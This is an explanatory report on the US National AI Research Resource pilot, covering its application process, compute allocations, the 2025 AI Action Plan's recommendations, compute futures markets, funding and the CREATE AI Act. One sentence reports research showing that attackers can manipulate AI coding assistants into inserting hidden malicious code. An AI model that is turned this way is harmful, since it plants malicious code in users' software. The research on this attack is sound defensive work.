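# The National AI Research Resource and research computing in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

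## What the National AI Research Resource is and how its pilot works

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US program that gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data, AI models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research across science and engineering, leads it. According to NSF, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations take part. NAIRR has run as a pilot since January 2024. Successful applicants get time on a supercomputer, credit with a cloud company or use of a commercial model, but no research money, so they have to pay for staff and everything else from other grants.

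Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study an AI model. Most of it comes from GPUs, graphics chips that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. It is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so eight chips running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. The unit is imprecise because a newer chip does more in an hour than an older one. An allocation is a fixed amount of time or credit that a project applies for and receives on a particular system.

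*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives applicants a sample request for 200 training runs that totals 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another kind of chip. The GPU part alone would take more than eight months on a single eight-GPU server running continuously. Most groups don't have the money to buy the hardware for this much computing, and even those that do have a poor case for buying it if they need it for one project and perhaps very little the year after. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a new machine for the state of Utah with 264 recent Nvidia GPUs, which depends on a $50 million, five-year partnership of the state, the university, a family foundation and two companies. In *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research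 Resource*, Antypas (2024), then director of NSF's computing office, relays one researcher's response to an early NSF survey that the university's machines could barely train the smallest models.

The compute needed to keep up also keeps growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) points out that the compute behind notable AI models doubles about every five months, and that the research group Epoch AI found that none of the notable models of 2024 came from academia.

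### From the 2020 Act to the pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave the idea of a shared national resource its first legal basis. The Act called on NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible and draw up a roadmap, but it did not create NAIRR itself. According to NSF, the task force began in June 2021. The law required its twelve technical experts to come in equal numbers from government, universities and private organizations.

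The task force's final report, released in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would buy resources for researchers, mainly computing, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment current. Running the organization would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million a year. One federal agency would serve as the administrative home, and a steering committee of agency heads would set direction. An independent operating entity would handle the daily work, but centers and companies that already ran similar computers would run the machines.

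The pilot that followed was far smaller. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required NSF to launch it, and NSF did so on January 24, 2024, with 11 agencies and 25 outside partners. That April, Antypas was still telling audiences that Congress had appropriated no money for NAIRR.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but the pilot continued, probably because of how NSF had set it up. It ran on supercomputers that NSF and other agencies already paid for, and on in-kind contributions (donated services rather than money) from partners who had signed up with NSF directly. None of this depended on the order, whose main practical effect had been to launch the pilot. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported 350 approved projects in April 2025. By September, NSF could cite the new administration's own policy. Its *Foundations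 for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) presents an operations center for NAIRR as a recommendation of America's AI Action Plan.

### Who may apply, and what happens to a request

Applicants must work through an organization in the United States. Universities, nonprofits, federal laboratories and state, local or tribal agencies qualify, as do startups and small businesses that hold federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of the systems are open to people who are not US citizens. The research or course must have an AI component, and the applicant must use an institutional email address rather than a Gmail account.

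There are four kinds of project, which Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, lay out for newcomers:

- Research projects are the original and most common route. They last up to twelve months and need a proposal of at most three pages.
- Classroom projects serve undergraduate and graduate courses and short training events. The instructor or a teaching assistant has to act as the first line of technical support.
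- Start-up projects last up to three months on a single system. The applicant fills in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and gets an answer within two weeks.
- Deep partnerships pair a research team with the staff of a company or other outside partner. Each partner sets its own topics and dates.

A research proposal must describe the scientific goal, the amount of compute and storage required, the help the team will need, and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in a roughly monthly cycle. They check whether the work fits the pilot's focus areas, the method is feasible, the team can start at once, the project needs the pilot's resources, and the estimate of compute and storage is sound. A matching committee, with a member from every resource provider, then assigns the approved projects to machines. Applicants who want only government systems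 can ask to be hidden from the companies on that committee.

The pilot sets no upper limit on a request, but the committee can cut the amount, or move the project to a different machine if the first choice is full. Applicants hear back within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. In return, projects must make their results public and file progress reports. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists these reports as due at one month, at six months and at the end of the project.

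Many proposals are rejected because applicants don't justify the amount of computing time they request. In one weak sample from Michael and Middelkoop, the applicant requests 18,000 node-hours on a Texas machine and says each node has four GPUs, which makes 72,000 GPU-hours. The earlier experiments cited as evidence used fewer than 6,000 in total, and the applicant doesn't explain the difference. Other proposals fail because they are written like grant applications, with pages on the importance of the subject and little on how many runs are needed or how long each will take. The start-up route helps because a team can measure a small job first and use the result to estimate a larger one.

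### What an allocation contains

Much of the hardware predates the pilot and serves other users too. NSF also allocates time on many of the same machines through ACCESS, an older program that is not specific to AI. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first six systems had a combined capacity equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that AI projects had received about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours on them. Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer in Tennessee that was due to retire that October, made up 87.5% of the capacity, and the other five systems together equaled roughly 600 H100s.

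NSF's newer machines have partly filled the gap. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed 608 Grace Hopper chips (each an H100-class GPU joined to a CPU) on Vista in Texas and 456 H100s on DeltaAI in Illinois. Centers in San Diego, Pittsburgh and Indiana bring the total for this generation to 1,360 GPUs. There are also more than 1,700 older GPUs, a research cloud at Indiana University, some experimental chips and a secure enclave for work on federal statistics. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead a separate strand, NAIRR Secure, for research on sensitive data.

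Companies contribute resources to the pilot that the government does not own. NSF lists the pledges: $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on its cloud; $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft; up to $1 million in model credits from OpenAI for research on safety, evaluations and social effects; and access to Anthropic's Claude for ten researchers working on climate. Pledged resources are not always available. The Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds were all "on pause" by September 2025 and still were in January 2026. According to Antypas, 266 projects had used agency resources and 172 had used industry resources as of March 2025, with some projects counted in both groups.

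Allocations can include computing time, online notebooks or credit for commercial models. David Baker, the University of Washington biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. A sample classroom request for 150 students includes online notebooks for 18 weeks, followed by 3,000 GPU-hours for a two-week final project. A sample request for a public data service with a million monthly users includes no hardware, only $16,000 of credit for a year of an OpenAI model. Michael and Middelkoop rate that request "excellent", although the prices it lists add up to $1,375 a month, not the $1,335 it states.

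KnotGym, a project at Cornell University, used a start-up allocation, the smallest research route. NSF designed these allocations for trying things out, and they involve a short form and a two-week review. The team used the computing time to train and test several AI methods in a simulated 3D world, where a model looks at images of a rope and has to tie a knot, untie it or turn it into another. The models did well at untying simple knots but got worse as the knots became more complex, a modest result that is useful for robotics. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the team presented the work at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues in AI research.

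### From "safe and trustworthy" to "interpretability, security and trust"

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, in early 2024, gave top priority to work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, defending them against attack and checking that they respect safety guarantees. Health, the environment and education were secondary priorities. Projects had six months, compared with twelve now.

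*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, lists the program's overall goals at the time as spurring innovation, increasing the diversity of talent, improving capacity, and advancing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The current goals are to speed up discovery, expand the AI workforce, increase the use of public and private resources, and "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". They no longer include diversity or the word "safe". Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, was one item in the first call and is now one of the program's overall goals.

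The larger change for applicants is that the topic that was once the theme of the whole call is now half of one of six focus areas, alongside AI methods for scientific discovery. Safety projects still receive allocations. The University of Utah's allocations in June 2026 included a project on detecting misalignment in language models, where a model's behavior departs from what its makers or users intend. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot to show that attackers can manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

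### Growth, acceptance and effect

The pilot has grown steadily, although the published counts use different units. After the first 18 months, NSF counted over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. In March 2026 it counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states. The pilot's home page that month, in a copy preserved by Longterm Wiki, listed more than 670 research projects and 67 classroom awards. In September 2026 NSF announced over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center that same month, gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators. The two September figures are probably consistent, since only the second includes educators.

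The pilot's first call drew more than 150 requests. Reviewers liked 50 of them, but there were resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, so fewer than one in four requests succeeded. By April 2025 the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350, a little under 60%. The true rate may be higher, because some of the 600 were presumably still under review. The gap between hours requested and hours granted would be a better measure of scarcity, but neither NSF's anniversary article nor its September announcement reports it.

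More than 600 people attended the annual meeting in March 2026. *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), by Internet2, the networking nonprofit that organized it, mentions "emerging needs" without naming any. Most of the specific complaints on record are older. In her review of the first year, Antypas noted that access to compute may need to be faster and more interactive, that researchers wanted secure systems for sensitive data, and that getting trustworthy data was a central difficulty. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that makes privacy software, adds that listing resources on a portal does little for researchers who need someone to work through the setup with them.

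These counts show that people requested and received resources. They don't measure whether the science was good or would have happened anyway. They may not even show that the resources were used, since an award can sit idle while a university's IT office decides whether to permit it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that give academics access to AI, including the pilot, and found that seven reported no measure of use or outcome beyond the number of awards.

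NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal year 2026 promised a study of either the pilot's lessons for a full NAIRR or its early outcomes and breakthroughs. NSF had not yet chosen between the two, and only the second concerns the pilot's effects. The September 2026 announcements included no findings from such a study. The final reports that every project must submit to NSF should provide data, but a convincing assessment of the pilot's effects would also need a comparison with similar teams that applied and were turned down.

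## What the Action Plan asks for and what has been done

The NAIRR pilot was eighteen months old when the White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The Plan covers topics including deregulation, chip manufacturing and biosecurity, and three of its recommendations concern NAIRR. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists them under "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", though a reader looking for research computing would probably try the parts on science or infrastructure first.

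An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download it, run it and change it. Most of the White House's case for such models is commercial or strategic. Startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can use them on data they can't send to an outside company, and American models could become the standard abroad. The White House makes the academic case in one sentence, noting that research "often relies on access to the weights and training data of a model". A scientist who can only send questions to a company's model can't look inside it, and can't repeat an experiment once the company has changed it. But a downloaded model is of little use without GPUs to run it on, which is presumably why the computing recommendations appear alongside the case for open models. The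 pilot doesn't fully match this reasoning, because some of what companies give it is credit for closed models, which come without weights or training data.

The three recommendations would do quite different things:

- A better financial market for compute would make it easier to buy large amounts for a short time.
- Partnerships with leading technology companies would bring more private computing, models, data and software into the pilot for researchers to use free of charge.
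- A "lean and sustainable" operations capability would add no compute. It would be the organization that connects researchers and teachers to whatever compute there is.

A later section of the Plan, on scientific datasets, includes two more requests. One is for NSF and the Energy Department to set up secure computing environments where approved users could apply AI to restricted federal data, such as records that identify people or firms. The other is for an online portal for the National Secure Data Service, an NSF demonstration project for controlled access to such data.

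None of these items comes with money or a deadline, which is normal for a White House plan, since only Congress can appropriate funds. More significantly, none calls for new public computing systems for general research use. Computing resources made up most of the task force's $2.6 billion proposal in 2023. Under the Plan, researchers would rely on companies, the market and the systems agencies already have.

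### How a market for compute would work

The White House complains that anyone who wants large-scale compute must often sign a long contract with a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the biggest cloud data centers. For example, a university team that needs 64 GPUs for 14 days would use 64 × 14 × 24 = 21,504 GPU-hours, which costs $53,760 at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour. If the provider rents those chips only by the year, the team has to pay about $1.4 million for 560,640 GPU-hours, which is 26 times as much, and the chips sit idle for 50 weeks.

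The Plan proposes copying the spot and forward markets that exist for commodities such as oil and grain. In a spot market, the team buys its two weeks when it needs them, at that day's price. In a forward market, it agrees on the price and quantity months ahead, so it can budget for a known cost. A team that plans in January for a run in June could fix the price at $2.50. If the spot price then rose to $3.50, the forward contract would save it $21,504. If the spot price fell to $1.50, the team would still owe $53,760 for computing that would cost $32,256 on the spot market.

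A futures contract is a standardized forward contract that trades on an exchange. The compute futures now planned would pay out money based on an index of rental prices, rather than deliver chips. The team would rent its GPUs in June at the going price and use the gain on its futures to cover the increase. CME Group (2026), the largest US futures exchange company, plans contracts that each represent a month's rent of an Nvidia chip. If a month is 730 hours, 29 contracts would roughly match the team's run. If the index rose by a dollar, the team would receive about $21,000, nearly all of the extra cost.

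In practice the match would be worse, because the index may not move with the price that a particular buyer pays. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) points out that rents differ by chip, location and contract terms, and that companies negotiate many of the large deals in private. Futures also don't help the team when a provider insists on a one-year contract. For that, the team needs a working spot market in large blocks of connected GPUs. Some hourly renting clearly exists already, since the index uses hourly prices.

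No version of this helps a group that has no money for compute, because a forward contract protects buyers against a price rise. An allocation from the pilot isn't cash, so the group still couldn't buy a contract with it. Exchanges also require a deposit from anyone who buys futures, and a research grant probably wouldn't cover it.

Universities might still benefit indirectly from tools for managing risk in compute. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler 2026) reports the trader Don Wilson's view that such tools would lower the cost of capital. Lenders to data centers lose money if rents collapse, so they may charge less interest if they can insure against that. Cheaper loans would lead to more data centers and, eventually, cheaper GPU-hours. Each step is plausible, but the argument depends on several of them. Wilson also has an interest in the outcome, since he founded DRW, the trading firm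 that backs CME's index provider, Silicon Data.

### Exchanges and the regulator since 2025

The Plan assigned the work on compute markets to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House science office and the NAIRR pilot, together with industry. Most of the visible activity has come from exchanges and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, which the recommendation doesn't mention.

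Three groups announced plans for markets in compute within three months in 2026. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, said on May 19 that it would launch GPU futures with a company called Ornn. Architect Financial Technologies announced plans for a compute exchange on May 28, according to Willkie's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026). On August 11, CME announced two contracts with Silicon Data, one on rents for Nvidia's H100 and the other for the newer B200. CME hoped to start trading on October 5.

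The CFTC responded on August 19 with a request for public comment on compute derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of compute. The request proposes no new rules, as Willkie notes. The commission sees possible uses in managing risk and in price discovery, the process by which open trading shows what something is worth. It also sees obstacles, including opaque pricing, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Opaque pricing matters for the White House's idea because a newcomer from a university would struggle in a market where few people know the going rate.

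Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time for its October date. The CFTC extended its review of the two contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and the consultation.

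*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the consultation drew more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing to launch at the end of October. One response came from the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group. According to EconoTimes, the group also wants contracts on the price of tokens, the small units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. Those contracts would suit a lab that pays for a commercial model and never rents a GPU, but the main users the group has in mind are data center operators, their lenders and AI developers.

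NIST could still help by developing an agreed way to compare an hour on one machine with an hour on another. A commodity market needs a standard unit, and the GPU-hour isn't one. CME's solution is a separate contract for each chip, which works until the chip is out of date. A common measure would help all buyers, including the committee that matches pilot projects to machines.

### More resources from companies

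The published counts show less progress on the recommendation to bring in more contributions from technology companies. NSF listed 28 private-sector partners in September 2025, a few weeks after the Plan, and "over 25" a year later. The count is a poor measure, since one large donation of GPU time is more useful to researchers than several small partners. Still, three of the pilot's big cloud offers were paused for at least part of that year, contrary to the recommendation's aim.

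Some companies have since offered support outside the pilot. NSF says Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among those that intend to help participants in its new program of regional computing hubs. This may give researchers more resources, but the support goes to regional groups of universities, not through the pilot's national application process.

### The Operations Center

NSF acted fastest on the operations capability. On September 2, 2025, six weeks after the Plan, it invited proposals for a NAIRR Operations Center, repeating the Plan's phrase "lean and sustainable." NSF offered a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years, structured as a cooperative agreement, which keeps the agency closely involved in the work.

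The center has three main jobs in its first 24 months. It sets up the organization, including the measures NSF will use to judge NAIRR's success. It builds services for users, above all a single web portal, and connects data and other resources to those services. It also works with the separately funded teams that run the pilot today and plans how to take over their work. In addition, the center must convene a forum of users, who elect their own chair and board. Pilot users have so far had surveys and annual meetings, so an elected body would give them a more regular way to raise concerns.

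NSF does not allow the center to use the money to carry out research projects, or to buy or run the main hardware that researchers compute on, though the center may run supporting equipment. It also may not hold competitions to select and fund the resources that NAIRR offers. So the organization that hears most about shortages will not be able to fix them by buying GPUs. It can tell NSF and the companies what users need, but it will depend on them to provide it.

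After 24 months, NSF will review the center's performance and agree on further milestones with it. NSF could renew the center for another five years if it has performed well, money is available, and NAIRR's priorities haven't changed.

The award, for the full $35 million over five years, went to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Bruch announced it on September 1, 2026, a little over thirteen months after the Plan, so the review should come around the autumn of 2028. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego center, is the director. The portal will build on software that the Texas center already uses for other national systems, and the staff will provide a list of machines, documentation, training and help for users.

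Both centers have run national research computers for decades, so they were a safe choice. The choice also suits a budget that averages $7 million a year. The task force had estimated that running the organization would cost eight or nine times as much. The two figures don't cover quite the same work, because the pilot's existing teams keep their own funding for now, but "lean" is still a fair description. "Sustainable" is harder to justify, since the center can only coordinate resources that others keep funding.

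### Data systems and restricted data

The largest data investment since the Plan is $83 million in awards that NSF announced on July 22, 2026, through the Integrated Data Systems and Services program. The program pays for systems that store scientific data, help researchers find it, and move it to the computers and AI models that will use it. Without such systems, a scientist with a GPU allocation may spend weeks collecting files in different formats from several archives before starting the first run.

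Two of the awards are in the program's category for national-scale systems:

- The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin leads Fabric for AI-Driven Science, or FabAID. It will link data repositories with computing resources, NAIRR among them, so that researchers can reach and organize very large scientific datasets, according to NSF (2026).
- The University of California San Diego leads the National Data Platform, with partners in Utah, Massachusetts, Texas and Washington State, as the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reports. It will join data, computing and AI tools at different sites into one framework. The award record from NSF estimates the total at $24.5 million through June 2031, with $11 million committed so far.

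ExecutiveGov reports that NSF will integrate the systems from this program into the pilot. This should be easier because San Diego's supercomputer center leads both the data platform and the Operations Center.

The Action Plan probably did not lead to these awards. NSF published the call for proposals, *Integrated Data Systems & Services* (2025), on August 6, 2025, two weeks after the Plan, and an agency rarely designs a national program that quickly. The awards also serve a different purpose. The Plan's two data items concern restricted federal data, where the difficulty is letting approved people run an analysis without releasing the records. FabAID and the National Data Platform mainly make scientific data easier to find and use.

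Work on secure computing also began before the Plan. The pilot included NAIRR Secure and an enclave for federal statistics, and NSF was already supporting demonstration projects that included secure environments for sensitive data. The Operations Center now has to set security requirements for users, partners and resources. These requirements are useful, but they don't by themselves give researchers access to any restricted dataset.

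### Regional hubs that buy their own machines

In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, its largest new program for access to compute, with up to ten hubs at first and no more than one per state or multistate region. Each hub is a consortium of universities and colleges, which NSF encourages to bring in companies, foundations and state or local governments. The program doesn't pay for compute. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) makes the consortium responsible for funding all computing, data and software, whether it buys machines or rents from a cloud.

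NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff, faculty training and course material. Typical awards are $4 million to $12 million over five years, or about $800,000 to $2.4 million a year. That is enough for a modest team of system administrators, security experts and "facilitators", who help researchers get their work running. Campuses often find this kind of help harder to fund than hardware, because it gives donors nothing to put their names on.

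Applicants must show that they have the computing resources or are acquiring them, and that the resources will remain available and suitable for all five years. Utah's $50 million partnership is close to what NSF has in mind. A state without such backers can ask for a planning grant first, but it still has to raise the money. NSF describes access to AI infrastructure as highly uneven across the country, and a program that depends on what a region can raise could make it more uneven. As a partial safeguard, each proposal must explain how the hub will serve smaller institutions and community colleges.

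Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, presented the arrangement as a strength. He said in NSF's announcement that pooling would unlock compute on a scale that "no individual stakeholder, and no federal program, could achieve alone". That is doubtful, since the Energy Department has built some of the world's largest supercomputers. But the statement makes the policy clear enough. The federal government organizes access to machines that others buy, which is consistent with the Action Plan.

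NSF describes the hubs as a response to two White House documents from July 2026, the report *Science: A New Golden Age* and a memorandum on research priorities. NSF expects the hubs to share resources and lessons with NAIRR, and encourages them to connect their systems so that a region can draw on outside capacity when its own is full. The share of a hub's hardware available to researchers from other states will depend on the consortium. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, with another round each November.

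### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched a separate program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. It is the administration's most prominent program in AI for science. The order directs the department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where scientists can train AI models for research and use AI agents to test ideas and automate experiments.

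Genesis and NAIRR share some equipment but differ in who chooses the research problems. In Genesis, the government selects problems in fields such as nuclear energy, critical materials and biotechnology, and gathers machines and people to solve them. Genesis's core users are scientists at the national laboratories and the universities and companies that work with them. NAIRR applicants propose their own questions and compete for computing time to work on them. A professor who wants GPUs for a class of 150 students has an obvious place to apply in NAIRR but not in Genesis.

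NSF now describes both its data-system awards and its hubs as support for Genesis. Its announcement of the Operations Center doesn't mention Genesis, but the center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that the center and Genesis are aligned because the center gives the wider research community a path to computing, data and training. She didn't describe how a NAIRR user could get time on the Genesis platform.

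## Money and legal status in Congress

Congress normally authorizes a federal program and funds it in separate steps. An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets its powers. It may include a spending ceiling, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides money for one fiscal year (FY), which runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. Congress directed $30 million to the NAIRR pilot for FY2026, but NAIRR has no authorization of its own.

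NSF can run the pilot anyway because its founding law of 1950 already lets it support research in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Congress funds the agency through six broad accounts, the main one being for research, rather than program by program. Congress may include instructions about particular programs in the appropriations act or the accompanying explanatory statement. A line about NAIRR in either document is enough to direct money to it, but only for that year.

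An authorization sets a ceiling on funding, but Congress must appropriate the money separately and can provide much less. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in FY2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, about half.

### Requests and appropriations, year by year

The pilot opened midway through FY2024 without its own appropriation. For FY2025 Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which mostly extends the previous year's funding and usually contains few instructions about individual programs. Any new federal money for the pilot in its first two budget years therefore probably came from NSF's general funds.

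The Trump administration's first full budget request, for FY2026, included the pilot but did not specify a separate amount for it. The relevant NSF chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, includes NAIRR in a total of $655 million for all of the agency's AI work and describes the pilot as a "proof of concept" for a possible full version. That total was slightly above the FY2024 level, even though the president wanted to cut NSF's overall budget by 57%.

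Congress rejected the cut. Senate appropriators proposed $30 million for the NAIRR pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), while House appropriators proposed $25 million. The final agreement adopted the Senate's figure, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* and the University of Colorado. It passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. The president signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year and after a record government shutdown.

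The agreement also limited how NSF could use its budget. According to the University of Colorado, NSF may not cut any of its directorates (its main research divisions) by more than 5%. Agencies also need the appropriations committees' approval before they reduce a program listed in the accompanying report, according to Federal Budget IQ. The National Academies' *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems* (2026) notes that parts of the joint explanatory language have the force of law. For one year, these provisions probably gave the pilot more protection than it had ever had.

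The sum is about a third of 1% of NSF's budget and about 7% of what the task force's plan would have cost in an average year.

For FY2027 the administration asked for a bigger role for NAIRR and a much smaller NSF. NSF's request describes moving NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage" and names it as a key investment of the computing directorate, but neither the AI pages nor the computing pages give a dollar figure for it. The total for AI is $655.23 million, identical to the previous request, which suggests that someone carried the number over. NSF's planned AI spending for FY2025 had since reached $965 million, so the same figure now means a cut of about a third.

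Cuts elsewhere in the NSF budget may matter more to NAIRR than its own budget line. The request would shrink the computing directorate from $933 million in FY2025 to $346 million, and the directorate's infrastructure funding from $136 million to $96 million. NAIRR runs largely on computers that NSF pays for under other budget lines, so it could keep its $30 million and still lose computing capacity. However, the request also includes $81 million to finish the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a new center for very large computations.

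Grants are the other weak point. A NAIRR allocation doesn't pay salaries, so under the proposed FY2027 cuts, many groups that might want GPU time would have nobody to use it. *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*, from the American Educational Research Association, puts the total request for NSF at $3.96 billion, 54.7% below FY2026. NSF would make about 2,100 grants, down from 5,800 in FY2025, and fund roughly 7% of proposals.

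The House appropriators' bill would give NSF $7 billion, a fifth less than in FY2026 but far more than the president requested. FY2027 began on October 1, 2026. When Congress hasn't passed a full-year bill by the start of the fiscal year, agencies normally run on a temporary continuing resolution at roughly the previous year's rate, or shut down if there isn't one. That rate would be $8.75 billion for NSF and about $30 million for NAIRR. A continuing resolution would be better for NAIRR than the president's request, but it would make it harder to move beyond the pilot because continuing resolutions generally don't allow new programs.

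### What the CREATE AI Act would set up

The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR the authorization it lacks. Members of both parties and both chambers first introduced it in July 2023, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* recounts, but it didn't become law in that Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it on March 26, 2025, as the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker, two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced a Senate version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), on April 29, 2026. A third Republican, Jon Husted, joined them two weeks later.

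On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to 0, after Obernolte had replaced its whole text. The committee's record of the meeting describes his replacement as "conforming and technical changes", but the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) differs from the original in important ways. The committee also added an amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR's resources able to work together.

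| | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must establish NAIRR | Within one year | Within one year | If NSF's director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Who sets direction | Steering subcommittee of agencies, chaired by the White House science office | NSF, with an advisory committee | NSF's director, coordinating with an existing interagency committee |
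| Program office inside NSF | Yes, with at least three full-time staff | Yes | Not required |
| Outside operating entity | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Donations | Cash, services and property | In-kind contributions | In-kind contributions |
| Fees | Allowed, with a free tier | Allowed, with a free tier | Allowed, with a free tier |
| Compute for safety, privacy and ethics projects | A "significant percentage" | No set share | No set share |
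| Funding level | None | None | None |

The substitute's biggest change is the condition at its start. NSF's director has to establish NAIRR only after determining that the pilot "is successful", and the text contains no test of success and no deadline for deciding. A supportive director could decide quickly, since NSF's announcements already describe the pilot as a success, but one who wanted the money for something else could wait indefinitely. The substitute also identifies the pilot by the October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked, which is probably harmless because the intended program is clear.

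When the substitute dropped the steering subcommittee, it also dropped most of the independent checks on NAIRR. Under the 2025 bill, the agencies on the subcommittee would have set performance measures, compared NAIRR with them at least once a year and overseen a periodic outside assessment. Under the substitute, if NSF appoints an operating entity to run NAIRR, that entity also publishes the annual report on NAIRR's performance, so it reviews its own work. This is a real loss because there is little evidence on what the pilot has achieved. The substitute does give NSF a simpler chain of command, since no second body has to approve its plans.

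The operating entity would do much of what the new Operations Center already does. NSF would have to choose the entity through competition and merit review. The San Diego center recently won a competition for very similar work, so NSF might try to give that center the role without a new competition. The substitute doesn't settle whether that would be allowed.

#### Who could use it, and on what terms

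All three versions admit much the same users as the pilot, though staff of federal agencies and federally funded research centers must show that their work requires access. State, local and tribal agencies aren't on the bills' lists of eligible users, so NSF and the White House science office would have to add them.

The security rules changed more. The 2025 bill and the Senate bill exclude anyone who works for or acts on behalf of the government of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The substitute instead bars any institution that operates within a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes those four countries. This could affect many more people. An American university with a campus in China might lose access for everyone on its American campuses, depending on whether NSF counts the Chinese campus as part of the university. The substitute also requires NAIRR's staff,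 but not its users, to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents.

The fee rules would let NSF charge for computing that the pilot now gives away. NSF could set different prices for different users and sell extra time at cost to those who had used up their free share. A startup might pay for a large training run, while a class of undergraduates paid nothing. Research must remain NAIRR's primary purpose. But under the substitute, the size of the free tier depends on appropriated funds, expected costs and demand, so a cut in appropriations would mean less free computing.

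The 2025 bill reserved a "significant percentage" of each year's compute for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security or trustworthiness, and gave such projects priority when demand exceeded supply. Neither 2026 text has any such rule. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), a press release from Sen. Todd Young's office, nevertheless presents the Senate bill as a way to improve AI's safety and reliability. The bill might do so indirectly, since safety researchers could apply along with everyone else, but its text doesn't contain the word "safety". The substitute retains a review of NAIRR's resources for safety, privacy and civil liberties concerns, and training on these subjects for new users.

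### The objection about money

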